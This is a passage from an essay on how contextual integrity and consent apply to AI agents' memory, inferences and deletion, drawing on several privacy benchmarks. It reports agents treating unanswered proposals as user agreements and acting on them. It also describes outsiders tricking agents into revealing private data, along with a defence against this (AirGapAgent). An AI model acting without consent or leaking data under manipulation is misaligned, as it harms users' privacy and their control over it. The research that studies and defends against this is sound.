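If nobody can see everywhere a fact is shared, the rules for sharing it have to be passed on with it. At present they often get lost, because agents tend to hand over summaries. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, had models summarise workplace conversations for another agent and scored how much survived, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. When GPT-5-mini was limited to 25 words, practical facts scored 0.997, but restrictions such as "for the coordinator only" scored 0.690, down from 0.954 in longer handoffs. When each agent recalled only part of its memory, the score for restrictions fell by a further 0.38 between the first and third handoffs.

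The wording of the restriction also mattered. GPT-5-mini revealed a sensitive fact in 44 of 48 outputs when there was no restriction, 35 of 48 when the fact came with advice to "use discretion", and 2 of 48 when it came with a plain instruction not to disclose it. In the same study, a correct list of permitted audiences nearly eliminated the leaks.

For Ana's antidepressant, a sufficient label would have to include:

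- the person it is about, so that an agent knows whose wishes count
- where it came from, which is a confidential conversation with HR
- what it is for, which is assigning her safe work
- who may receive it, by role: HR and whoever draws up the rota
- what anyone else may hear, such as "no nights, driving or machinery"

Consent could supply part of this. Ana can say that the fact is confidential, and only she can say that she would be happy for her manager to know. But she may never have heard of the rota agent, in which case she can't put it on a list. The agent holding the fact would have to ask her about any recipient she hadn't foreseen, and an agent at another company may have no way to reach her. She also can't fill in the label for her brother's debts, because personal data often belongs to several people at once. *IDP-Bench* (2026) starts from this premise and tests how well models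 protect such data.

A contextual norm is better at covering recipients nobody named, because it identifies them by role. Most people would accept that those responsible for safety may know about a medical risk, while a manager needs to know only the resulting restriction. That norm is enough to fill in most of Ana's label before anyone asks her. Contextual norms work less well when a fact passes between contexts with different norms, or when the receiving agent serves several roles at once, as a shared office agent does.

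The best label would therefore take its defaults from the norm and let the person make exceptions. In Robb's case, the default would be "buyers, once the seller has agreed to the visit", and Robb would give that agreement. But an outside company that receives Ana's facts could remove or ignore the label, so her assistant should send the neutral version whenever that is enough for the task.

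## Can contextual integrity govern what an agent infers?

A label can travel with the fact about Ana's antidepressant because she disclosed it in a particular conversation, for a particular reason. That doesn't work for a conclusion her assistant reaches by itself. For example, it might use the missed deadline and other clues to guess that her depression is getting worse. Ana never said so and may not believe it. There is no obvious point at which she could consent, because nobody asked her for this information and she had no chance to withhold it. Contextual integrity compares a new flow with the norms of the context the information came from, but no one sent this information.

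In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a loan applicant shares her name and address with a lender, whose agent infers that she is a woman in a small town. The work calls this inference a flow that she did not initiate and could not have refused, and argues that inferring a protected attribute unprompted is unlawful even before anyone discriminates. But calling the inference itself a flow is odd, since nothing has yet passed from one party to another. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) instead concludes that contextual integrity leaves out inferred information and so can't explain many of the privacy violations that AI makes possible.

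### Which norms apply to a conclusion?

In her 2019 article, Nissenbaum compares data to a food chain. Purchases and step counts are low on the chain, and analysts derive "higher-order" facts from them, such as pregnancy or heart disease. The American retailer Target analysed purchases to work out which customers were pregnant. Companies tend to defend such inferences by arguing that they obtained the original data legitimately and may reason about it as they like. On that view, a medical insurer that acquired a fitness company's data could treat any predictions of heart disease it made from that data as more fitness data. *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* considers the similar principle that someone who waives their right to privacy over some information also waives it over whatever others infer from that information.

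Nissenbaum rejects the companies' argument. If people accept that Facebook may know a user's sexual orientation only when the user posts it, Facebook violates that norm by inferring the orientation from the user's friends. Sometimes the norm for a conclusion should also restrict the data used to reach it. Similarly, the US government proposed registering buyers of large amounts of ammonium nitrate, which is harmless as a fertiliser, because terrorists had made bombs with it. But Nissenbaum doesn't claim that norms always carry over from data to conclusions or from conclusions to data. An evaluator has to judge each flow of a conclusion separately, even if the reasoning that produced it is sound.

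This answers much of the objection. "Ana's depression is getting worse" is health information about Ana, so if the assistant tells her manager, the evaluator can fill in all five parameters as usual. The norm concerns health information and managers in general, so it applies even though Ana never said this in an earlier conversation.

The objection is stronger for what Nissenbaum calls data primitives, such as mouse clicks and motion-sensor signals, which mean nothing to people until someone interprets them. People have no norms about gyroscope readings, yet she describes an attempt to predict impulsivity, a personality disorder, from such phone data. Ana's chats are in ordinary language, so the objection matters less for them than for an agent connected to her phone. Nissenbaum offers no full solution, but she would require companies to let others inspect such inferences and to prove that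 they do no harm.

### Concluding, storing, acting and telling

The word "inference" covers up to four acts, and the two standards are not equally good at judging them.

| What the assistant does | Notice and consent | Contextual integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Concludes that Ana's depression is worse | Can rule this out only in advance, by category | Has no flow to judge, unless the norms also cover use |
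| Stores the conclusion | Can require the assistant to show it to her and ask | Can object if Ana gave the facts only to get an answer |
| Acts on it, for example by moving her meetings | Can require the assistant to ask first | Can ask whether the action fits the purpose for which she gave the facts |
| Tells her manager | Can require the assistant to ask first | Can judge it fully, and finds a breach |

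An assistant can't ask permission before drawing a particular conclusion, because asking "May I conclude that your depression is getting worse?" shows that it already has. Ana could refuse all conclusions about her health in advance, but that would make the assistant less helpful, since it has to guess at people's moods and circumstances to be of much use. Friends make such guesses too, and no norm forbids it. It seems reasonable to allow passing conclusions that help with the current request, and to restrict deliberate searches, like Target's, for sensitive ones. Storing a conclusion deserves more scrutiny than drawing it, because a stored guess is available for every later task.

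In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) tested how people react to such conclusions. They built a tool that drew inferences from the exported ChatGPT histories of 18 regular users, who judged 215 of these inferences. The participants were more curious than distressed, though most found at least one inference uncomfortable. Some disliked an inference because it misrepresented them. Others accepted that it was accurate but wanted it hidden, or saw little value in the system having it. Participants were generally comfortable with the chatbot's provider using the inferences, but much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps doing so.

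So the recipient mattered to these users, although it had no detectable effect in Tran and colleagues' survey of chat logs. The sample is small, and people may be more relaxed about a research tool's guesses than about conclusions an agent has already used. Some participants wanted to prevent an inference, some to correct it, and some only to limit who could use it. These differences support judging the four acts separately.

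### A secret that nobody stated

Even careful users may not notice what their remarks reveal in combination. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to note the date of an appointment and, in another session, mentions the programme code used to book it. In a third session, a public directory entry shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic. Together, the three sessions reveal that the user is going to counselling at that clinic on that date. If the user later asks for a packing list, the agent might include this information in its answer.

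Their benchmark, MemJoin, contains 288 invented cases of this kind. Each has four or five sessions, a secret linking the user to a sensitive service or attribute, a place and a date, and a later task that doesn't require the secret. Three language models checked that no single session revealed the secret, and at least two of them had to work it out from the whole history.

The researchers tested six memory systems. Each wrote its memories session by session, then retrieved at most five entries for the task. The same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote every answer and was instructed not to volunteer private facts the task didn't need. It did each task three times, and a case counted as a disclosure if at least two answers stated the whole secret about the right person.

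| What the model received | Cases disclosed | Runs in which it received the service, place and date | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 13.9% | 100.0% | 20.1% |
| MemGPT | 11.1% | 100.0% | 18.1% |
| Mem0 | 9.4% | 64.8% | 14.6% |
| SimpleMem | 9.4% | 81.5% | 14.2% |
| MemoryBank | 8.7% | 98.4% | 14.6% |
| LangMem | 5.9% | 60.2% | 13.5% |
| Full history | 22.9% | 100.0% | 18.1% |
| No history | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.8% |

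The model disclosed fewer secrets with every memory system than with the full history, but not necessarily because it withheld them. LangMem and Mem0 often failed to supply the facts needed to state the secret. When the researchers gave the model everything in the store instead of five entries, disclosures rose for all six systems. Memory may also have caused some disclosures. In 15 of the 40 cases where the model disclosed the secret with A-Mem, it did not do so when it read the full history, although chance differences between runs could explain some of these.

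In the most informative test, the researchers replaced the names and identifiers that linked entries, and looked only at cases where the service, place and date stayed visible. Disclosures fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem and from 15.0% to 1.9% with MemGPT. Much of the risk therefore comes from the links between entries, which a filter that checks entries one at a time would miss. Asking for consent to each entry would miss it too, because Ana could approve every memory without seeing one that looked like a secret.

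The best defence was a second model that checked each finished answer against information about what the task permitted. It cut disclosures to zero with A-Mem and to 0.3% with MemGPT. Checking at this stage suits contextual integrity, because both the recipient and the assembled secret are known by then. But someone had to supply that information about what was permitted. A privacy instruction to the first model roughly halved disclosures with MemGPT but barely helped with A-Mem, where they fell from 13.9% to 13.2%.

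The rates may not carry over to commercial assistants. Yang and colleagues tested seven fairly small models, and disclosure from retrieved memory ranged from 0.7% to 20.1%. The main model completed few of the tasks, and language models graded the answers without a systematic human check. A stronger model might be better at combining clues, better at withholding information, or both. Real memories also contain a lot that a model could combine, since Dash and colleagues found psychological content in about half of the ChatGPT memories they studied.

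### When the conclusion is false

The secrets in MemJoin follow from what the user said. Agents also store conclusions that don't follow from what the user said, including conclusions about what the user has agreed to. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that offers to decline all future cold sales pitches without asking. The user changes the subject without answering. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should ask what to do, because the user never accepted the offer.

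The researchers tested two existing personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, each with two models. When the agents stored a proposal that the user hadn't answered, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86% to 100% of the time. Turning memory on made the agents 4 to 14 percentage points more likely to carry out unanswered proposals. The researchers also compared pairs of cases that differed only in whether the user had accepted the proposal. The agents acted correctly in both cases of a pair at most 21% of the time.

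This is a problem for notice and consent, whose great practical advantage is that someone can check whether a person agreed. If the memory records an agreement that never happened, an agent that consults it will find permission. Chen and colleagues therefore added a ledger that records who proposed an arrangement, whether the user accepted it and where it applies, and they made the agent check it before consequential actions. In a test with LangMem, unauthorised actions fell from 44% to 8% with a Qwen model and from 30% to 9% with a DeepSeek model.

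A false conclusion wrongs a person differently from a true one. If Ana's depression is getting worse, telling her manager exposes something she might have kept to herself, and the remedy is to limit who knows. If it isn't, the assistant is wrong about her health, and others may treat her accordingly. Keeping the conclusion secret is then only a partial remedy, because the assistant could go on clearing her calendar without telling anyone why. Correcting the mistake can also reduce her privacy, since she might have to discuss her health with her manager to show that he is wrong. Monteiro and colleagues' participants made a similar distinction. Some wanted misleading inferences corrected or removed, while others could accept an accurate one if fewer parties could use it.

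Contextual integrity rules out the false message to the manager, because he shouldn't receive such information about Ana whether or not it is true. It works less well if the assistant tells her psychiatrist, with her general permission to pass on health information. All five parameters look right, and none of them concerns accuracy. An evaluator can still reject the message at the second stage, because a false report doesn't help a psychiatrist treat her, but must first find out that it is false.

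### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, propose a legal remedy that would test the accuracy of inferences. They describe inferences as "economy class" personal data under the GDPR, because people have weaker rights to see, correct and delete inferences about them than data they supplied. The European Court of Justice has mostly interpreted data protection law as covering the data used in an assessment, and has left the assessment itself to other laws.

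Their right would cover "high-risk" inferences. These either invade privacy or damage reputation, or are hard to verify but feed into important decisions. Before drawing them on a large scale, a company would have to justify three things:

- why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable

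People could then challenge the result. If a company wrongly infers that Jessie owns a home, documents should be enough to prove the error. If it predicts that Jade will default on a loan within five years, nobody can yet prove it wrong, but Jade could argue that the data was irrelevant or incomplete. The company would still make the final decision. Germany once had similar rules for credit scoring. They required sound methods and relevant data, and banned predictions based only on someone's address.

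The first two justifications overlap with contextual integrity, since both concern whether a use of information is acceptable for its purpose. The third adds the missing test of accuracy, and the right itself applies before the company has told anyone anything. But the right was designed for companies that make the same kind of inference about many people. The conclusion about Ana's depression was unplanned, so nobody could have justified it beforehand. A company could justify broad types of inference in advance, such as conclusions about health drawn from work messages, and show users the conclusions it stores so that they can challenge them. With those changes, the proposal seems more like a useful addition to contextual integrity than a rival.

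Accuracy scores would not settle every question about inference. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) criticise developers for forcing complex concepts to fit the available data. They ask whether a model that guesses people's politics from their faces with 72% accuracy should count as working, and admit they can't say what score would be high enough. A missed deadline is similarly poor evidence of depression, because people miss deadlines for many reasons. Engelmann and Nissenbaum also reject the idea that privacy rules are hopeless because AI can infer "everything from everything". Even if restrictions on types of data fail, the law can restrict who receives a conclusion and what they may do with it.

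Predictions about the more distant future are harder to check, and people seem less willing to have them passed on. Shore Ingber and Andalibi surveyed 598 people, in a study summarised by Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, about AI outputs going to advertisers, government agencies, technology firms or medical teams. Participants found it more appropriate to pass on outputs about the present or near future than distant predictions, particularly about identity or major life events. They also felt more ownership of outputs about the present or near future.

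The vignettes gave the outputs public-interest purposes, so they don't show how people would rate commercial use by an advertiser. The researchers explain the result by psychological distance, but participants may also have doubted that distant predictions were reliable. Either way, "Ana seems low this week" and "Ana will probably need long sick leave next year" should count as different types of information. The second could harm her more at work, where she might lose a promotion over something that never happens. But distance shouldn't always count against a prediction, since a doctor may need to know a patient's risk of heart disease years ahead.

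### The insurance form that never names the illness

An assistant can also reveal a fact by sharing evidence from which the recipient can infer it. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists this as one of the three typical ways agents violate privacy.

*Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of X, a cancer survivor in a country where the law lets survivors keep a past diagnosis from insurers. While using a chatbot with memory switched on, X mentions a fear that the cancer will return. X later asks the same chatbot to help with an insurance questionnaire. The chatbot's draft leaves out the cancer, but it mentions X's routine follow-ups at a hospital and describes a gap in X's career as "health-related". X submits the draft, and the insurer's software, which has no access to the chatbot, rates X as a higher risk.

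KC and colleagues call this a compositional harm, meaning that it comes from the whole chain. They set three conditions:

1. Each step is lawful by itself.
2. Each step is necessary, so removing or changing any one of them would have prevented the harm.
3. The chain carries information out of its original setting against that setting's norms, or against a law protecting it, with a real effect on the person.

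The researchers raise two objections to their first condition. The chatbot's draft may already breach purpose limitation, and the insurer may breach the survivors' law if that law covers indirect signs of a diagnosis. They reply that "personalised assistance" is a broad enough purpose to include the draft, and that an insurer breaking the law in this way would not know it. Their reply is a fair criticism of legal reviews that examine one company at a time. But under contextual integrity, the draft can be wrong before the insurer does anything, because it puts hints from a conversation about X's fears into a form for someone who isn't entitled to the diagnosis. To judge the draft, an evaluator need only consider what an underwriter would infer from those hints.

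How we judge the draft also depends on what the form asks. If it asks only for employment dates, the chatbot had no reason to add "health-related". If it asks whether X attends hospital regularly, leaving out the follow-ups could make the answer false, and the form may be at fault for asking.

The second condition is too strict. Suppose the insurer also bought pharmacy data that would have led it to the same guess. Removing either the chatbot's hints or the pharmacy data would then change nothing, so neither leak would be necessary. Under the definition there would be no compositional harm, even though X would be no better off than with one leak. A better condition would require that each step either contributed to the result or would have been enough without the other.

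The third condition makes sense for a court awarding damages, but not for an assistant, which has to choose its words before anyone knows the premium. If the insurer guessed correctly but charged X the normal price, the guess would have no real effect, yet it would still be a breach under contextual integrity. The condition also works badly for false guesses. If the hospital visits were for an old knee injury and the insurer suspected cancer, X could pay more even though no information about cancer had left any setting.

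Consent gives X little protection here. X switched memory on, asked for the help and submitted the answers. KC and colleagues point out that any legal challenge would lead back to X's own words. But someone can approve a sentence without foreseeing what an underwriter will conclude from it. The assistant could make the approval more meaningful by explaining that "health-related" may suggest a serious illness and asking X whether to leave it out.

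## Can contextual norms be built into a memory system?

A warning about the phrase "health-related" helps X only if the chatbot detects what the phrase reveals. Benchmarks show that models often miss such implications, so researchers have tried to build contextual norms into the model's training or the system around it. A system can apply a norm when it stores a fact, retrieves it for a task, or checks an output before sending it.

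### Writing, retrieving or checking

When Ana mentions her treatment, the system can identify who is speaking, who else is in the conversation and why the subject came up. It should record these details then, because later summaries tend to drop them. But what she will ask for next month is still unknown. If the system applies a norm only at this point, it must either decline to store the fact, as Claude does by default with health information, or make it available for every later use. Without the fact, Ana would get a worse sleep plan. Many designs have no check on new entries, which Ding and colleagues call "the missing gate".

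At retrieval, the system has access to the task and usually the recipient's identity. If it leaves a fact out of the context window, the model can't repeat it. But someone or something has to interpret the task, and a request such as "help me with this" gives little indication of what the task needs. Retrieval also happens before the model writes its response, so the system may withhold a whole entry when a vaguer version would have been useful and harmless.

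An output check has access to both the message and its recipient, which is why it worked best against the pieced-together secrets in MemJoin. But it catches only what it recognises. In *Authorization Before Context*, the independent researcher Sibo Liu (2026) also objects that an output check comes too late, since the model has already read the fact and removing it from the reply can't undo that.

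Ana, though, is concerned about her manager reading about her depression, and a check that stops the message prevents that. Liu's objection is stronger when a fact influences an action without appearing in the text. If the assistant chooses a hotel near a clinic because it has read about her treatment, the booking contains no mention of the treatment for a check to remove.

### Training a model to judge the flow

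CIMemories concludes that models need to reason about context, and that better prompts or larger models won't be enough. *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes that conclusion alongside *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, Inan and colleagues, 2025), which tries to teach models such reasoning.

They began with a prompt. Before writing anything, the model had to go through each personal detail and decide whether sharing it was necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers to the same request and learns to favour those with higher scores. GPT-4 wrote about 700 practice cases, each with a task and a mixture of details that the task required and details that the model should withhold. Lan's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy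 Intelligent Systems*, gives the score for an answer in the correct format:

score = (required details included ÷ all required details) − (restricted details included ÷ all restricted details)

An answer that includes every required detail and one of two restricted details scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Writing nothing and copying everything both score 0, so the model gains nothing from either shortcut.

On new cases of the same kind, the share of answers that included everything required and nothing restricted rose for all six models. It rose from 24.5% to 73.4% for Mistral 7B and from 37.5% to 50.0% for the largest model, Qwen2.5 14B. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* reports results for four of the models on PrivacyLens, the older benchmark that tests models as agents. Another model rated the helpfulness of the four models' actions from 0 to 3.

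| Model | Leakage: original | With the prompt | After training | Helpfulness, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.9% | 28.8% | 31.1% | 1.78, 1.17, 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.3% | 44.8% | 33.7% | 1.99, 2.13, 2.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 21.3% | 18.5% | 1.05, 1.29, 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 52.9% | 42.8% | 33.9% | 2.37, 2.27, 2.30 |

The prompt reduced Mistral's helpfulness by about a third, and training restored that helpfulness while keeping most of the privacy gain. Neither method reduced Llama's overall leakage, but Llama was so unhelpful to begin with that it had fewer chances to leak. Among its helpful answers, leakage fell from 38.9% to 29.4% after training.

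On larger commercial models from 2025, the researchers tested only the prompt. It reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's leaks from 29.0% of cases to 19.7%, but its helpfulness score also fell, from 2.75 to 2.31. Claude 3.7 Sonnet leaked less and became slightly more helpful, so reducing leaks doesn't always make a model less helpful.

The trained models other than Llama still leaked in about a third of cases. The scoring may be partly responsible, because it searched answers for keywords and, like the judge in CIMemories, could miss vaguer hints. The thesis acknowledges that this method is coarse and suggests using a model as the judge instead.

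Training also builds in the norms of whoever labelled the practice cases, here GPT-4. *Context Reasoner* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach compliance with privacy and safety requirements, but someone still has to choose those requirements. Ana can't inspect a norm in the model's weights as she could a written rule. A prompt is also easier to adapt to one user's wishes.

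### Checking the message before it goes

Microsoft's other approach, PrivacyChecker, works with existing models without further training. It describes each flow of information in a planned action by the five parameters of contextual integrity, then labels the flow "allow" or "withhold" and gives a reason. Developers can add fixed rules, such as keeping phone numbers private. The check can run as a standing instruction to the agent, inside a specific tool, or as a separate gate before the agent acts.

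On PrivacyLens, PrivacyChecker reduced GPT-4o's leakage from 33.1% to 8.3%. Microsoft then tested OpenAI's o3 with live tools such as Gmail and Notion. With two tools, PrivacyChecker cut leakage from 24.3% under a general privacy instruction to 6.7%, a reduction of nearly three quarters. With three tools, leakage fell from 28.6% to 16.7%, a reduction of only about two fifths. The weaker result matters because agents are heading towards more complex settings. Microsoft reports that agents could still complete their tasks, but gives no helpfulness scores for PrivacyChecker.

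With its five-parameter list, PrivacyChecker follows the first stage of contextual integrity fairly closely. When it runs as a standing instruction, the same model writes and checks the message, so it may miss an inappropriate detail both times. A separate gate could use a different model, but that model would need information about the task, which the model Goel and Gurevych used to redact drafts lacked.

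### Choosing the data before anyone asks

A model can't reveal a fact that the system never gives it. *Air Gap* (Bagdasaryan, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea in an early design called AirGapAgent, which was designed to stop outsiders from tricking an agent into revealing information by inventing a new situation. In one example, an agent is booking a restaurant table when the other side claims that aliens are invading and demands the user's age to save the Earth.

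AirGapAgent uses two models. The first, the minimizer, reads the user's task and stored data and selects what the task needs before any outsider says anything. The second talks to the outsider and has access only to that selection. If a hotel's agent claimed to need Ana's medical history in case of emergency, the second model would not have it.

With Gemini Ultra, an ordinary agent protected 94.4% of private data when outsiders asked plainly, but only 45.2% when they tried to trick it. AirGapAgent protected 97.2% and 96.7% respectively. It was less useful, though, supplying 88.7% of the data that outsiders could properly have when they asked plainly, compared with 98.9% for the ordinary agent. With GPT-4, AirGapAgent's protection fell to 86.8% under attack because its minimizer had let through some data it should have held back.

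All these models are long out of date, but one of the design's problems still applies, which is that the minimizer needs a precise task. Replacing the task with a general area such as "recommendations" reduced average protection against plain questions from 96.8% to 68.6%. A vague request to an all-purpose assistant would cause the same problem.

The minimizer can also leave out information that a doctor's office legitimately needs. Bagdasaryan and colleagues propose that the agent then ask the user, reserving just-in-time consent for when the default selection has failed.

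### Labelling a fact with its audience

AirGapAgent still relies on a model's judgment, even though it makes that judgment earlier. In September 2026, Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, replaced it with a test of membership that ordinary code can perform. The design is for an agent that joins private and group conversations on its owner's behalf. The rule works as follows:

1. When the system records an item, it labels the item with its audience, meaning everyone present in the conversation, always including the owner. It gets their identities from the email or chat service. If it can't tell who was present, it doesn't save the item.
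2. When the system combines several items into one, such as a summary, the new item's audience is the intersection of the sources' audiences. Only people who could see every source can see the result.
3. Before each call to the model, the system checks who is in the current conversation. It admits an item only if all of them belong to the item's audience. If it can't identify someone, it admits only public items.
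4. Only an explicit grant can widen an audience. Each grant covers one item and one named group of people.

The system admits an item if V ⊆ A, where V is the set of people in the conversation and A is either the item's audience or a group named in a grant.

Suppose Ana's assistant takes part in her family's chats. In a group chat, Ana, her brother and her sister agree to split the cost of a trip for their mother. In a separate chat with Ana, her brother says he is in debt. The assistant infers from these two facts that he may not be able to pay his share, and writes this in a summary.

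| Who is in the conversation | Trip | Debts | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ana and her brother | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ana and her sister | Yes | No | No |
| All three | Yes | No | No |
| Ana and someone unidentified | No | No | No |

If her brother later wants their sister to know about the debts, a grant can add all three siblings as an audience for that information. The summary stays restricted, because derived items depend on the original audiences of their sources and don't inherit grants. This is cautious, but it prevents permission to share one fact from extending to everything the system has concluded from it.

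The rule can also be too strict. Ana mentioned the debts to her assistant when nobody else was there, so the rule would limit their audience to her. The assistant could not raise them even in a chat with her brother, who already knows about them.

### The test on 10,000 histories

Liu generated 10,000 synthetic histories of conversations among several people and compared ways of retrieving memories from them. Two versions of the audience-bound system assembled 200,000 contexts, none of which contained a forbidden item. Unscoped retrieval, which ranks memories by relevance and ignores who is present, put at least one forbidden item into 82% of its 100,000 contexts.

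The zero follows from the rule itself, so it mainly confirms that the code applies the rule correctly. The 82% comes from histories that Liu filled with similar facts about different people, so it is not an estimate for real assistants. A forbidden item can also be in the context without being disclosed. With unscoped retrieval, AI judges found that only 7 of 9,984 answers gave a fact about the wrong person, although a forbidden fact can affect a reply in other ways.

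The test is more informative about usefulness. When each system could retrieve five items, the audience-bound versions found 97.2% of the evidence that the people present were entitled to see. Unscoped retrieval found 67.4%, because facts about other people took up some of the five places. A simpler system that retrieved 20 items by relevance and then removed the forbidden ones also found 97.2%. Developers might therefore get much of the benefit by adding a filter to an existing memory system, as long as forbidden items don't fill all 20 places.

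All of this assumes that the system can correctly identify who is present. In a smaller test with missing, forged or conflicting evidence of identity, a system that granted access when in doubt exposed forbidden items in 11 of 13 attempts. One that showed only public items when in doubt exposed none, but it withheld 15 of the 43 items that people were entitled to see. On a shared account, the service would presumably identify everyone as the owner, and the rule would show them everything.

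### The other four parameters

Liu acknowledges that the system implements "only the recipient slice" of contextual integrity. It doesn't consider what kind of information an item contains, whom it is about or the condition under which someone shared it.

So a fact can reach a permitted person for the wrong purpose. Suppose Ana, her manager and her assistant discuss her treatment to arrange time off, which makes her manager part of the audience for that fact. When the three meet months later to discuss a promotion, the rule allows the fact to be used again because the same people are present. Audiences also consist of individuals rather than roles, so a colleague who hears Ana complain about her workload remains in the audience for that complaint after becoming her boss.

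The rule doesn't fully cover the message about the missed deadline either. Ana is alone with her assistant when she asks for the message, so every item in her memory can enter the context, and the assistant then sends the message to someone else. Liu's guarantee doesn't cover the authorisation of actions. A developer could close this gap by treating the recipient of a planned message as present in the conversation. The rule would then keep Ana's treatment out of the message to her manager, but it would also keep the treatment out of an insurance claim that needs it, because the insurer wasn't present when she mentioned it.

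Ding and colleagues define the scope of a stored item more broadly than Liu's audience, to include the task, tool and period for which a system may use it. Purpose is harder to check with a label and a membership test than audience is, because a chat service can list who is present but nobody supplies a list of what a conversation is for. Someone has to decide whether a chat about Ana's hours concerns her health or her performance. If a model decides, the guarantee depends on the model judging the purpose correctly.

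Grants, which are a form of consent, can settle some of these cases. Each grant names an item and the people who may see it, so it is more specific than a memory switch. Grants are also hard to fake, because the system requires an authenticated decision and a remark in a chat can't create a grant. This requirement would help with agents that record unanswered proposals as agreements. Liu's design therefore follows a rough norm by default, that people who heard something may hear it again, and uses consent for exceptions.

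However, the rule does not require a grant to come from the person the fact is about. Ana could tell their sister about her brother's debts against his wishes, and the system would treat the grant as valid. Grants also sometimes fail in practice. In one test, after Liu built the design into an existing agent, the owner approved wider sharing of a private item, but the agent still wrongly declined to answer in all five attempts.

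### Should work, health and home have separate memories?

A simpler solution is to give each part of life its own store. In *What AI “remembers” about you is privacy’s next frontier* (MIT Technology Review, January 2026), Ruchika Joshi and Miranda Bogen argue for more structure. They observe that people ask one agent to write to their boss, give medical advice and plan a budget for presents. Most agents then store all this information in "single, unstructured repositories", although context, purpose or permissions may once have kept it separate. When the agent connects to other apps or agents, the data can seep into shared pools and expose a whole picture of someone's life.

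Separate stores suit contextual integrity because each one roughly matches a social context. They are also easy to understand. Ana can tell that her health store should stay closed while she writes to her manager, without having to predict every recipient. Some people want separation even when privacy doesn't concern them. Gonzalez (2026), in *Claude’s memory is like the movie “Memento”, and that’s a good thing*, describes a friend who wanted memory for individual projects only and didn't want a machine to remind him of something he had written years earlier in a completely different context.

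The main drawback of separate stores is that some tasks need information from more than one. A sleep plan needs Ana's working hours as well as her treatment, and a request for sick leave involves both health and work. Liu's test gives some idea of how much strict separation misses. A system that kept each session's memories apart found 74.0% of the permitted evidence in its first five items, compared with 97.2% for the audience-bound versions, and it levelled off at 75.0% even with 20 items. Stores for work, health and home would be much broader than single sessions, so they would probably miss less.

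Broad stores also don't separate people within a context. If the home store holds both the brother's debts and the plans for the trip, opening it in the family chat exposes the debts. And the system has to choose a store for each remark it saves. If it files Ana's treatment under work because she mentioned it while complaining about a deadline, having separate stores won't keep the treatment out of her work conversations.

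Joshi and Bogen's criticism applies to a store without structure. A single store with good labels could keep contexts apart and still let one fact belong to two of them, but only if every search respects the labels. A closed store still protects its contents if one label is wrong. For an all-purpose assistant, the best arrangement is probably a few separate stores with audience labels inside them. Ana could then let the assistant use her working hours in the sleep plan without opening the rest of her work memory.

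An output check on the finished message would still be necessary, because nothing else could catch a guess the assistant makes from memory it is allowed to use. Even with the health store closed, the assistant might see the missed deadline and a cancelled meeting in Ana's work memory, both of which her manager may already have known about, and tell the manager that she seems unwell.

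## Can a person take information back from an agent?

Separate stores, audience labels and output checks limit where a stored fact can go, but Ana may want the fact gone altogether. Suppose she regrets mentioning her depression and tells her assistant to forget it, and the assistant replies that it has. The company could mean at least five different things by this:

- It hides the fact, so that Ana no longer sees it on the page listing her memories.
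- It stops retrieving the fact, so that the model no longer has it in the context window.
- It deletes the record that holds Ana's own words.
- It deletes everything derived from that record, such as summaries, profiles and embeddings.
- It undoes the fact's effects on the model's weights, on people who have received it and on decisions already made.

Ana can't tell from the reply which of these has happened. Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, write that a user reasonably expects a deleted interaction to stop affecting the agent's persistent behaviour. That seems right for a request to "forget". It means deleting the derived memories too, since a summary can affect replies long after the original message is gone. Few people would expect the company to retrieve an email that the assistant has already sent. "Delete chat" is a narrower request than "forget", but most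 users would still be surprised if a profile built from the chat remained after the chat was deleted.

### What one deleted sentence leaves behind

Ana's sentence enters her chat history. That evening the system might use it to write a separate fact and a summary of the day, and a week later might use the summary to write a profile. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes this sequence for a user's door code. If the user deletes only the message, the fact, the summary and the profile remain. Copies may also remain in the search index, in last night's backup, and in parts of the database file that the software has marked as free but not yet overwritten.

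To test whether deleted information can be recovered, Ameur and colleagues had a small language model write memories from long conversations between two people. It wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns, or single messages. The researchers had planted secrets in 35 of the turns, which they then deleted. Someone with a copy of every file could still recover all 35 secrets. Encrypting each item separately and destroying the keys to the deleted turns removed the leftover fragments of those turns, but 22 secrets still leaked, at least in outline, through memories the model had written. With a larger model and more conversations, 70 of 71 secrets survived ordinary deletion and 67 survived the destruction of the keys.

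This is a much harder test than asking the assistant what it remembers, because it assumes that someone has stolen or seized the files. But it can expose copies that a user would never find. Ameur and colleagues found that the delete function of mem0, a widely used memory library, writes a deleted memory's text into a history table. In a small trial, they searched mem0 for memories about three secrets and deleted every match. None of the remaining memories mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still in the files.

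In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured how much deleted information remains in each layer of storage. They planted random codes in 50 chat histories, deleted the codes in various ways, and then tried to get the agent to repeat them. Their Forgetting Residue Score is the share of codes the agent repeated. The table gives the worst score in any layer for the model Gemma 3 12B.

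| What the system kept | Before deletion | Original messages cleaned | Summaries cleaned too |
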